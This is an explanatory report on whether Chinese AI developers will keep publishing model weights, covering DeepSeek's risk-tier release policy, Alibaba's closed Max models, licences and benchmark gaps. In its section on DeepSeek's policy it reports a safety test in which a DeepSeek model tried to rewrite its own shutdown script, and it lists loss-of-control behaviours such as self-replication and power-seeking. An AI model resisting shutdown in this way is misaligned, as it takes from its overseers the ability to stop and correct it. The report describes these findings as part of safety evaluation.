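# Whether Chinese AI developers will keep releasing model weights as they approach the frontier

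## What it means to stay open near the frontier

Chinese AI developers publish the weights of most of their strongest models, so anyone can download and run them independently. The leading American laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. It is unclear whether this difference will persist if Chinese models catch up in quality, and in late 2026 the main Chinese developers made different choices about releasing weights. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published the weights of its flagship model in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). On 16 November the e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba launched its own flagship, Qwen4-Max, but kept the weights closed (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). In December DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou,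 made the release of its most capable weights conditional on a safety review (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

### What a download contains

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies those numbers by others stored in the model, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The stored numbers are called weights, and they start out random. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts each weight to make the correct next token more probable, so everything the model learns is stored in the weights.

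Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, so their prompts stay on those machines. A company with strict privacy rules gains most from this, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data to change how it behaves. This spares a business the cost of training a model from scratch. Customers of a closed model can do only what the developer's app or API allows.

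Few people have the hardware to use the largest models this way. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), of which about 104 billion are used in each step of the calculation. At one byte per parameter, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes, and a server needs to keep nearly all of it in fast memory to answer at a useful speed. When DeepSeek (2026) published a model a fifth of that size in September, it invited organisations with about 2,000 graphics chips to get in touch about running it at scale. Third-party hosts run the published model on their own chips and sell access to people who can't run it themselves.

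Releasing a model's weights is permanent, because the developer can delete its own download page but not the copies already on servers around the world. It can, however, withdraw a model that it hosts. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro, its larger model, and that customers who requested it would get the newer V4.1-Flash instead. Anyone who had downloaded V4-Pro could keep using it. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, reported a more drastic case from June, when Anthropic suspended access to its top models, Mythos and Fable, for users worldwide after the Trump administration imposed export controls. Such an order could not have recalled a model already stored on thousands of private hard disks.

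A developer that releases weights also loses the means to correct a mistake. A company that sells access can filter dangerous requests, ban a customer or quickly patch a flaw. These protections are part of the service and are not included in the weights, as 刘 (2026) points out about DeepSeek's new policy in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek therefore switches off the service's safeguards when it tests any model it may release, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

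Chinese companies and newspapers usually call models with released weights "open source". The term comes from software, where it fits better. Programmers can read a program's source code, find out why it fails, change the faulty line and rebuild it. Weights are produced by training, and nobody can read off from them why a model gave a particular answer. Without the training data and training code, an outsider can alter the model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek* that many people would reserve the name "open-source AI" for developers who share the data and code too. Few developers do. Nvidia is an exception, and Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, credit it with publishing the vast majority of the data behind its Nemotron models.

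### Several decisions under one word

Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations publishing capable models by the end of 2025. These include start-ups, university laboratories and internet groups with their own data centres, and each decides for itself whether to release weights. A user who wants to download a strong model needs only one of them to stay open. When Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro had been online for more than a week. In Alibaba's own charts, Kimi scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 48.5 for Qwen4-Max. The loss of one flagship may therefore change little for users unless it was the last strong open model.

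A developer can also keep releasing models while holding back its flagship. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, it said that smaller Qwen4 models would follow, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026). TechNode reported that by 4 December Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, about one-seventieth as many as the flagship. Counting Alibaba's releases would not show that it had changed course.

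Openness also depends on how soon developers release the weights after launching a model. DeepSeek's September launch post for V4.1-Flash linked to the weights, so there was no delay. Moonshot AI opened its Kimi K3.1 Pro service at once and promised the weights within twelve days (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Alibaba launched its previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, on 3 August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters*, 2026) and published the weights on 13 August (Lv, *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*, 2026). Delays this short hardly affect anyone, but a six-month delay would. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July and launched its successor on 23 October, so a developer that waited six months would be releasing a model it had already replaced.

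A model's licence determines what people may lawfully do with its weights. In 2024 Alibaba limited some sizes of Qwen 2.5 to research, and DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3. A year later both had moved to permissive licences, MIT for DeepSeek-R1 and Apache 2.0 for Qwen3. DeepSeek still uses MIT for its latest release, V4.1-Flash-1017, which Brand and Lambert remarked on in October because licences elsewhere were becoming "more bespoke and exclusionary". Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 may be an example. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that developers may download, run and adapt the model for internal research or end-user products. That wording does not mention third-party hosts, who would compete with Moonshot's own API.

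Finally, a model may be open in one country and not in another. Chinese developers post their weights on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing model files, where foreign users can download them as easily as Chinese ones. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed requiring government approval before frontier models go abroad. Brand and Lambert thought the alarm about this was overblown because the draft would automatically approve open-source technology, but they reported that others saw it as a framework for later control. Foreign governments can also impose limits. In the same month, the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement.

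Taken together, these decisions place a developer on a scale of five steps:

1. **Full release.** The developer publishes the flagship's weights within about a month of launch, under a permissive licence, for users in any country.
2. **Restricted release.** The flagship's weights come out just as promptly, but the licence limits commercial use or some countries cannot have them.
3. **Delayed release.** The flagship's weights come out months after launch, typically when a stronger model has taken its place.
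4. **Partial release.** The developer publishes smaller models and keeps the flagship closed.
5. **Full closure.** The developer publishes no new weights.

The scale describes one developer at one date. China as a whole is best judged by its most open developer with a model near the frontier. A tiered release policy such as DeepSeek's has no fixed place on the scale, because one model can fall at step 1 and a more dangerous successor at step 4.

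### How close the Chinese models are

DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. Its quality and low cost surprised investors, and the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Other Chinese firms also opened their models. Baidu, whose chief executive had championed closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family that June, and in September Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. By December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues found, 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. The models then grew past a trillion parameters, with DeepSeek's V4 in April 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. On 13 August Alibaba published the weights of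 a model from its top "Max" tier for the first time, but when it released Qwen4-Max in November, it kept the weights private.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines many benchmarks into one index. In late July it ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 23 October it gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. No open-weight model had come so close to the top before. By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released newer models, so the Chinese position was weaker than these figures suggest.

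The two rankings allow a rough estimate of the gap in months. Opus 5.5 was the only model above Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and it was not yet on the list in July, so an American model must have first reached K3.1 Pro's level between late July and 23 October. If K3.1 Pro is still the best Chinese model, the strongest downloadable weights in early December match what American companies were selling six weeks to a little over four months earlier.

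The upper end of that range is the safer working figure. Developers know which benchmarks the rankings use and can train for them, and Meinhardt and colleagues point out that CAISI found many leading models scoring differently under independent testing than in their makers' reports. Results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 also differ depending on who runs the test. Moonshot AI reported 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 65.7 for its own model, Kimi. Three weeks later, Alibaba's charts, as relayed by Stan, put Kimi ahead at 67.2 and Opus 5.5 at 59.6, almost seven points lower than Moonshot had reported. Tests by government institutes are another way to check the gap.

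All these comparisons concern the public frontier, the models that outsiders can use. American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. Work on future models can also slow down without the public seeing it. According to 刘, OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved the start of training for its next generation from November to January. A Chinese model that matched every public American model would still trail the best models inside the American companies, by a margin that outsiders cannot measure.

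### The main developers in early December 2026

A dash in the table marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Developer | Latest flagship (launch) | Weights released? | Licence | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash (10 September, updated 17 October) | Yes | MIT | None |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (23 October) | Yes | — (Kimi K3: local use for research and end-user products) | About 12 days |
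| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (16 November) | No | None | Not applicable (Qwen3.8-Max: 10 days) |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (by 20 October) | Yes | — | — |
| MiniMax | M4 (by 4 December) | — | — | — |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 (by August, since replaced) | Yes | — | — |

DeepSeek is at step 1 of the scale. Moonshot is at step 1 or 2, depending on how far its licence limits commercial hosting. Alibaba reached one of the top two steps in August but dropped to step 4 in November. The leading open model can also change quickly. On 20 October, Brand and Lambert listed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro as the top open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's ranking. Moonshot launched a stronger one three days later.

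DeepSeek's place at the top of the scale is less secure than it looks in the table. V4.1-Flash is the smallest model in a new family and counts as the flagship only because it outperformed the older V4-Pro. A larger V4.1-Pro appeared to be in limited testing by 8 November, according to 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026). The article relies on one outside developer's benchmark, in which the model that DeepSeek was then serving as V4-Pro solved 32 of 50 tasks, compared with 24 for the August version. DeepSeek had announced no launch by early December. When it launches V4.1-Pro, it will have to decide under its new policy whether to publish the weights.

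## DeepSeek: openness subject to risk tiers

DeepSeek's decision on whether to publish the weights of V4.1-Pro will be its first under a written rule about when to withhold them. Before December 2026, the company routinely released its flagship models, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had publicly explained its general stance in favour of openness. The policy it posted on 3 December keeps that stance but makes release harder as a model nears the frontier.

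### Liang's case for openness

Liang made his money in computer-driven trading as a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek began in July 2023 as a High-Flyer company that aimed to build artificial general intelligence, as 路, 邓 and colleagues recount in *DeepSeek完全实用手册* (2025). High-Flyer funded the company, so it could do research without having to sell much.

Liang explained his reasons most fully in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication Waves. The interviewer noted that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had begun open and later closed their models, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. Liang said it would not, because it was more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first.

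He argued that secrecy gives a company only a short lead when a technology is changing fast. OpenAI had kept its models closed, and others were catching up anyway. He thought competitors could not copy a team that had learned by doing the work, so DeepSeek gave away little of lasting value when it published a model. He also thought openness helped the company attract and keep good researchers, who take pride in seeing others build on their work. He described openness as more a matter of culture than of business. He wanted Chinese companies, which had long built products on other countries' inventions, to start contributing some of their own.

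Most of this would still apply if DeepSeek caught up. Liang's example of failed secrecy was OpenAI, then the leader, so he can't have meant the argument only for followers. But it depends on followers catching up soon. A developer whose rivals were a year behind would give up more by publishing than one with a lead of six weeks. The word "first" also leaves room for a later stage, when the ecosystem exists and the company wants to earn from it. The risk of someone misusing a published model, the whole subject of the December policy, had no part in his reasoning.

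In its own documents, DeepSeek justifies openness more by its benefits to the public. In an undated guide to how its models work, DeepSeek describes itself as a research team "adhering to an open-source approach" and says it wants to make the technology widely accessible. The December policy adds that outsiders can inspect a published model, that users can keep their data on their own machines, and that defenders can adapt the model without depending on a single supplier.

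### The release record

By February 2025 DeepSeek had released more than a dozen open models, according to 路 and colleagues. V3, released on 26 December 2024, still had a restricted licence. R1 came less than a month later under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek also used the MIT licence for its March 2025 update of V3 and for V3.1 and V3.2 later that year. V4 followed in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash in September, and MIT remains the company's usual licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

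DeepSeek loosened its terms as its models improved, the opposite of what one would expect from a company preparing to stop releasing weights. But it trailed the leading American models throughout those years, and by the second half of 2026 it trailed Moonshot as well. Its record is good evidence of what it does when it is behind, but can't settle what it would do with a model that nobody else could match.

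DeepSeek's openness is also limited to its weights. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. DeepSeek had named broad categories, such as web pages, e-books and data licensed from third parties, but received no credit for this.

### How the December policy works

On the evening of 3 December, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its systemic risk management policy in the transparency section of its website. The next day the file was gone. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) shows the page on both dates and relies on copies that users had saved. It reports no explanation for the removal, so DeepSeek may have dropped the policy or may be revising it. Everything known about the rules comes from the 3 December version.

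Under the policy, DeepSeek assesses its hosted service (the website and the API) separately from the weights it publishes. Approval to sell a model through the API does not cover the weights, as ChinaTechNews points out, so DeepSeek can sell a model for months while keeping its weights private.

The assessment covers four areas of risk:

- **Cyberattacks:** the ability to carry out attacks on a large scale.
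- **Chemical and biological risks:** help that makes it easier to design, obtain, spread or use such weapons.
- **Harmful manipulation:** persuasion or deception that sways large numbers of people, or a few people whose decisions matter a great deal.
- **Loss of control:** a situation in which humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, lists self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changed goals among the behaviours that count.

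The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists nearly the same four risks, but adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. DeepSeek probably had European rules in mind when it drew up its list.

In each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Inclination matters because ability alone does not determine how dangerous a model is. 刘 reports that the policy distinguishes a model that can deceive but shows no tendency to do so from one that deceives unprompted.

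DeepSeek switches off its hosted service's safeguards when it tests any model it may publish, and a recent evaluation shows how much this can change the result. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to test the August version of V4-Pro, and Concordia published its findings on 25 November. In one test, ChinaTechNews reports, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The lower figure would badly understate how often a downloaded model does this, because it runs without those guardrails.

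DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that the public can download and with the world's leading models available only through a controlled interface. This comparison puts the model in one of three tiers for each area of risk, regardless of its overall benchmark ranking. The table combines accounts from 刘, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, and 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026).

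| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier reference | Red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; DeepSeek considers a staged release; the ethics committee approves |
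| L3 | Level with or above the frontier reference | Red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin, and the ethics committee approves; otherwise no release |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek has decided not to cross. DeepSeek draws on the second version of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It contains five kinds of red line across the four areas. Each depends on where people would use the model, who might do the harm and which ability would make it possible. A model's tier depends on other developers' models and determines how closely DeepSeek has to examine it. Whether DeepSeek can release an L2 or L3 model depends on the red-line analysis, which concerns the harm itself.

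For each type of harm, DeepSeek records its severity and likelihood, and how uncertain the estimate is and why. It also records how much the release would add to the existing risk and how the risk accumulates over time. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

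The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts.

### A model that is strong only at cyberattacks

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that is unremarkable in three of the four areas but very good at breaking into computer systems. The scores here are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

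| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier reference | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 58 | 75 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 40 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 52 | 65 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 41 | 60 | L1 |

In each row, the new model is L1 if it scores below the best open-weight model, L2 if it matches or beats that model but scores below the frontier reference, and L3 if it matches or beats the frontier reference.

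DeepSeek can't release the model's chemistry knowledge while withholding its hacking ability, because both are spread through the same weights. The single L2 result therefore blocks the whole release until the company completes a red-line analysis for cyberattacks and the committee agrees. In the meantime, DeepSeek could sell the model through its API, if it passes the assessment for that channel, or retrain it to be worse at hacking. If its hacking score fell to 55, the model would be L1 in every category. According to 观察者网, Alibaba and Tencent have announced steps of this kind to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models.

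If Moonshot published an open-weight model that scored 66 for cyberattacks before the committee met, DeepSeek's model, which scores 62, would fall below the open-weight reference. It would drop to L1 and need only the ordinary assessment, even though its hacking ability had not changed. This is sensible up to a point, since an attacker who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one. But the weaker model may need far fewer chips to run, so releasing it could give that ability to people who could never have used the stronger one. The tiers don't reflect this, although DeepSeek's record of how much a release adds to the existing risk might.

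The order of release therefore matters, because the developer with the best open-weight model needs special approval for its next advance, while a follower slightly behind goes through the ordinary check. A series of small improvements could also add up to a large advance in open models without any single release looking large. DeepSeek's requirement to record accumulated risk may be intended to catch this.

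DeepSeek defines a model as L3 once it matches the frontier in a risk area. With the frontier for cyberattacks at 75, moving from 74 to 75 would be enough. L2 is the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed ones, so it shrinks as open models catch up. If Moonshot published a model that scored 75, L2 would disappear for cyberattacks. A new DeepSeek model would then be L1 at 74, which means routine release, and L3 at 76, which means a presumption against release. If an open-weight model overtook every closed one, a new model scoring between it and the best closed model would fit the definitions of both L1 and L3, and the rules as 程 reports them do not settle which applies.

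It also matters whether DeepSeek compares a candidate with the single best closed model or with the leading group. On Artificial Analysis's general index in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was below Claude Opus 5.5 but above the strongest models of OpenAI and Google, so it would have reached the frontier only if DeepSeek used the leading group. The index does not measure any of DeepSeek's four risk areas, but similarly close scores within one of them would raise the same question.

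The open-weight reference for V4.1-Pro will probably be Kimi K3.1 Pro. If V4.1-Pro is weaker than Kimi in all four areas, DeepSeek can publish it after an ordinary assessment, and Moonshot will have made DeepSeek's release easier. If it matches or exceeds Kimi in any area, the release needs the committee's approval. L3 looks less likely because American companies have released newer models since October, but a single area would be enough to put V4.1-Pro there.

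### What the policy commits DeepSeek to

The tiers restrict which models DeepSeek may publish but don't require it to publish any. DeepSeek could keep even an L1 model closed because the API was earning well, without breaking these rules. Its commitment to openness rests on a separate declaration at the start of the document that it adheres to the open-weight route. The declaration seems sincere, and DeepSeek's record supports it. But the reported text sets no deadline, and keeping the flagship closed while publishing smaller models could still pass for an open-weight route.

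ChinaTechNews takes the policy to mean that DeepSeek will keep using the MIT licence. It may, but 程 reports that DeepSeek also plans for its licence and acceptable-use terms to address the harms in all four areas. The MIT licence has no rules against misuse, so DeepSeek would have to add some or publish separate terms, which would have doubtful legal force over people who download the weights. A ban on building weapons would hardly affect ordinary users, so this alone would not make DeepSeek much less open.

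DeepSeek describes the document as an internal framework, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). Nobody outside the company enforces it, and the committee that reviews major amendments consists of people who work for DeepSeek. The file disappeared within a day, which shows how easily the policy could change. 刘 doubts more generally that companies will keep voluntary safety promises when these conflict with their business interests.

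According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek requires an L3 model to have a "sufficient" margin between the remaining risk and the red line, but gives no number and relies on experts to decide. Two honest committees could therefore disagree about the same results. 程 lists measuring this margin among the difficulties that the whole industry still faces. It will be harder for persuasion than for hacking, because testers can count how many systems a model breaks into, but a laboratory test gives only limited evidence of whether it would sway millions of people.

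DeepSeek separates the teams that test for safety from those that manage releases, which should make the test results more trustworthy. The committee that makes the final decision is less independent, because it includes product and operations staff as well as the safety team, and some members will have a stake in the launch or in API revenue. Those interests could bias the decision towards releasing the weights, to draw attention to the model, or towards keeping them private, to win paying customers.

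DeepSeek promises a model card with each release of a general-purpose model. The card should confirm that the company has assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results, including those of outside testers, and give the reasons for the release decision. DeepSeek does not promise to publish the full analysis of the safety margin, but this is still more than it offered before. According to Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, the *South China Morning Post* reported in September 2025 that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks without releasing the results. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek let Concordia publish an unflattering finding about one of its models.

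The limits on disclosure matter most when DeepSeek withholds a model, because an unjustified refusal to release weights is much harder to expose than an unjustified release. Any competent laboratory can download published weights and show that they are dangerous. But if DeepSeek keeps the weights private and cites a thin safety margin, nobody outside can check that claim by running the model without its guardrails.

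For models below the frontier, the policy is best read as a promise to stay open, with extra checks for the strongest. DeepSeek has kept its models open for years and now has a procedure that lets it continue. At the frontier, the policy serves mainly as a justification for withholding weights, because the default is not to release them and the company alone decides on exceptions. DeepSeek could keep V4.1-Pro or its successor closed without contradicting anything it has written. Its safety concerns might well be sincere, since giving everyone a model that matches the world's best at cyberattacks carries serious risks.

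If DeepSeek withholds a model, its later actions would help to reveal why. Under its rules, a model held back for safety should become easier to publish once a rival releases a stronger open-weight one. If DeepSeek then releases the weights, the policy has probably worked as described. If it keeps them private even though the model has dropped to L1 in every area, the reason is more likely commercial, or the Chinese government may be behind the decision.

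### New investors and who decides

Because the policy leaves so much to DeepSeek, it matters who controls the company. In 2024 Liang told Waves that he had no plans to raise money soon and that money had never been the problem, unlike the embargo on advanced chips. By October 2026 he was raising a large round. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, puts it at no less than $12 billion, with backing from Tencent, the internet group that owns WeChat. CNBC's sources gave a figure of as much as $15 billion, and Chinese media reported around 100 billion yuan. Yicai, the financial newspaper that carried 刘's report, said in a headline on 19 November that the round had 31 backers and that Liang still had control, but left open whether the round had closed.

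If Liang does keep control, the new shareholders cannot force him to close the models, and his own views remain the best guide to what DeepSeek will do, though the policy will last only as long as he holds those views. His situation has also changed since 2024, when High-Flyer paid for everything and he could say that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing. Investors who have put in billions will want to know how they will get a return, and it is harder to charge for a flagship model that anyone can host.

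DeepSeek's shareholders may disagree about whether it should keep releasing weights. In February 2025 Tencent added R1 to its own chatbot, Yuanbao, and needed no special agreement because the weights were free. Tencent would gain as a shareholder if DeepSeek earned more from a closed model, but it also runs DeepSeek's models for its own customers and would lose free access to new ones.

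## Alibaba: closed Max models and the August 2026 reversal

Alibaba releases the weights of most Qwen models, but since January 2025 it has sold its top tier, called Max, only as a service. The one exception is Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights it published in August 2026. Three months later, it kept its next flagship closed. DeepSeek, by contrast, released its flagships for years before it wrote down when it might withhold one.

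### The release record

Alibaba launched its first Max model, Qwen2.5-Max, on 29 January 2025, during the Lunar New Year holiday. 德闻 (2025) took the odd timing as a sign of how much pressure DeepSeek's sudden rise had put on its Chinese competitors. DeepSeek had just released R1 for anyone to download, but Alibaba offered Qwen2.5-Max only through an API and a chat app.

Qwen3-Max, a closed model that customers paid to use, followed in September 2025. It had a trillion parameters, more than four times as many as Qwen3-235B-A22B, then the largest general-purpose Qwen3 model with open weights, but it scored slightly lower on Artificial Analysis's index. The Max tier later overtook Qwen's open models. Qwen3.7-Max, launched in May 2026, was the top Chinese model and seventh in the world on the same index, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

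The table lists the main language models from Qwen3-Max onward. Its sources are Qwen's own list of open releases, press reports and, for April and May, the launch dates on Product Hunt's *Qwen3* page. In the model names, the number before "B" is the total number of parameters in billions, and the number after "A" is how many billion are used to process each token.

| Date | Sold only as a service | Weights published |
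|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B |
| January 2026 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | |
| February to March 2026 | | Eight Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8B to 397B |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Qwen3.6-27B |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | |
| August 2026 | | Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | |
| December 2026 | | Qwen4-35B-A3B |

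The right-hand column explains Alibaba's reputation. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, translated from the Chinese technology site 36Kr, says the company had released more than 400 open models by March 2026. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* puts downloads from Hugging Face at over 700 million by January. A user who knew Alibaba only from Hugging Face could easily have thought it released all its models openly.

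### The argument over API revenue

In January 2026 Chinese media reported that Alibaba was divided over this arrangement. The technical team wanted to release the weights in full, while management was more concerned with API revenue. This account is second-hand, from *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), which cites a 30 January article in the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. Caixin's *Alibaba Sets Sights on ChatGPT and Gemini With New AI Model* (2026) reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen3-Max-Thinking on 26 January and that businesses could reach it only through the API.

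LatePost, a Chinese business publication, similarly reported in March that people inside Alibaba had asked whether open models were costing it direct API sales. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* translates the report. LatePost did not describe engineers and managers as divided on this question or name anyone who had raised it. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) adds that Alibaba was trying to assess the effect on sales. Given these reports, it is fairly safe to say that Alibaba debated how openness affected its sales, but it is much less certain how sharply the two sides disagreed.

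LatePost's story was mainly about the resignation of Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, on 3 March. He announced it on X early the next morning. Yu Bowen, who ran post-training (the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour), left at the same time. Hui Binyuan, who worked on coding models, had already left in January, according to Caixin's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026), and LatePost reported that he had joined Meta.

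The reporting supports a reorganisation and internal competition, neither of which concerned publishing weights, as better explanations for these departures than the balance between open models and revenue, a link that CnTechPost inferred. Alibaba was about to break up the Qwen team, which handled every stage of training, and merge the pieces with other groups in its Tongyi Lab. Lin had argued for a year that those stages belonged closer together, and the change left him with fewer people to manage. At a staff meeting on 4 March, Alibaba's head of personnel admitted that the company had explained the reorganisation badly. Lu (2026) reported in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* that, according to a source, Alibaba had also set Lin's team in competition with one led by the AI scholar Steven Hoi.

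Zhou Jingren was still chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud on 4 March, when he answered staff questions about hiring and computing power, and a memo the next day put him in temporary charge of Tongyi Lab. He left after that, so the dates do not support Cheung and Wang's suggestion, in an article from 30 January, that the split over openness may also have contributed to his departure.

The strongest advocate of openness may not have been among those who resigned. Former staff told 36Kr that Lin and his predecessor, Zhou Chang, had pushed Alibaba to open its models early on. But an AI-generated digest published with Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) says that insiders credited the open-source strategy to Zhou Jingren. The digest is weak evidence because it gets the year of Lin's resignation wrong, but it makes it harder to interpret the March resignations as a defeat for supporters of open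 models.

In a memo of 5 March, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company would keep its open-source strategy and spend more on research. He also set up and led a task force on foundation models, joined by Zhou Jingren and one other colleague, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him*. Wu's promise did not commit Alibaba to releasing the Max models' weights, because its open-source strategy already excluded them.

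### The August release

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, within days of Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3. On 3 August it opened the service and said it would release the weights the following week (Alibaba, 2026). Lv dates the release to 13 August, while Qwen's own list gives 12 August; both dates fit that schedule. The release came five months after Alibaba lost the engineer whom many outsiders saw as the guardian of its open models.

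*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* explains that the weights Alibaba published were less capable than its hosted model. The hosted model could read images and video and take a million tokens in one prompt, while the published weights handled only text and shorter prompts. A company that wanted the model to check scanned invoices, for instance, still had to buy access. Alibaba released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B in full on 14 August under Apache 2.0.

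The flagship's custom licence was based on MIT but added conditions for large businesses. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue has to credit the model. A company that sells access to the model, or a coding assistant built on it, needs a separate licence once that business earns more than $50 million a year. A hospital could therefore run Qwen3.8-Max on its own servers without owing Alibaba anything, while a rival cloud company earning $60 million a year from hosting it would have to negotiate a licence. These terms put the August release at step 2 of the scale, restricted release.

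Alibaba did not explain why it had changed course. The launch statement describes the model's abilities at length but gives only a date for the weights. On the model's page, Qwen notes that this was the "first time" it had opened a Max-class model. Any motive therefore has to be inferred from the circumstances, which point to competition.

Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Pro on the date Lv gives for the release of Alibaba's weights, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. Meta, which had been keeping its best models closed, said it would publish the weights of its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's index, eleven points more than Qwen3.7-Max but two fewer than Kimi K3. It also cost more to use than Kimi K3, at $1.13 per benchmark task against $0.86.

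A closed Qwen3.8-Max would have been hard to sell because customers would have paid more per task for it than for a higher-scoring model they could download. By publishing the weights, Alibaba gave up little exclusivity and rejoined a competition that other Chinese developers had continued without it. DW reported that Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose 7% after the launch, but this was before the weights came out, and it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to the promise to release them.

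### Why a cloud company might give models away

DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly sell access to their models. Alibaba also rents out the computers that models run on, so it can earn money from a model after giving it away. According to LatePost, Alibaba sees influence and open-source contributions as means to commercial ends, chiefly growing its AI cloud and a consumer app.

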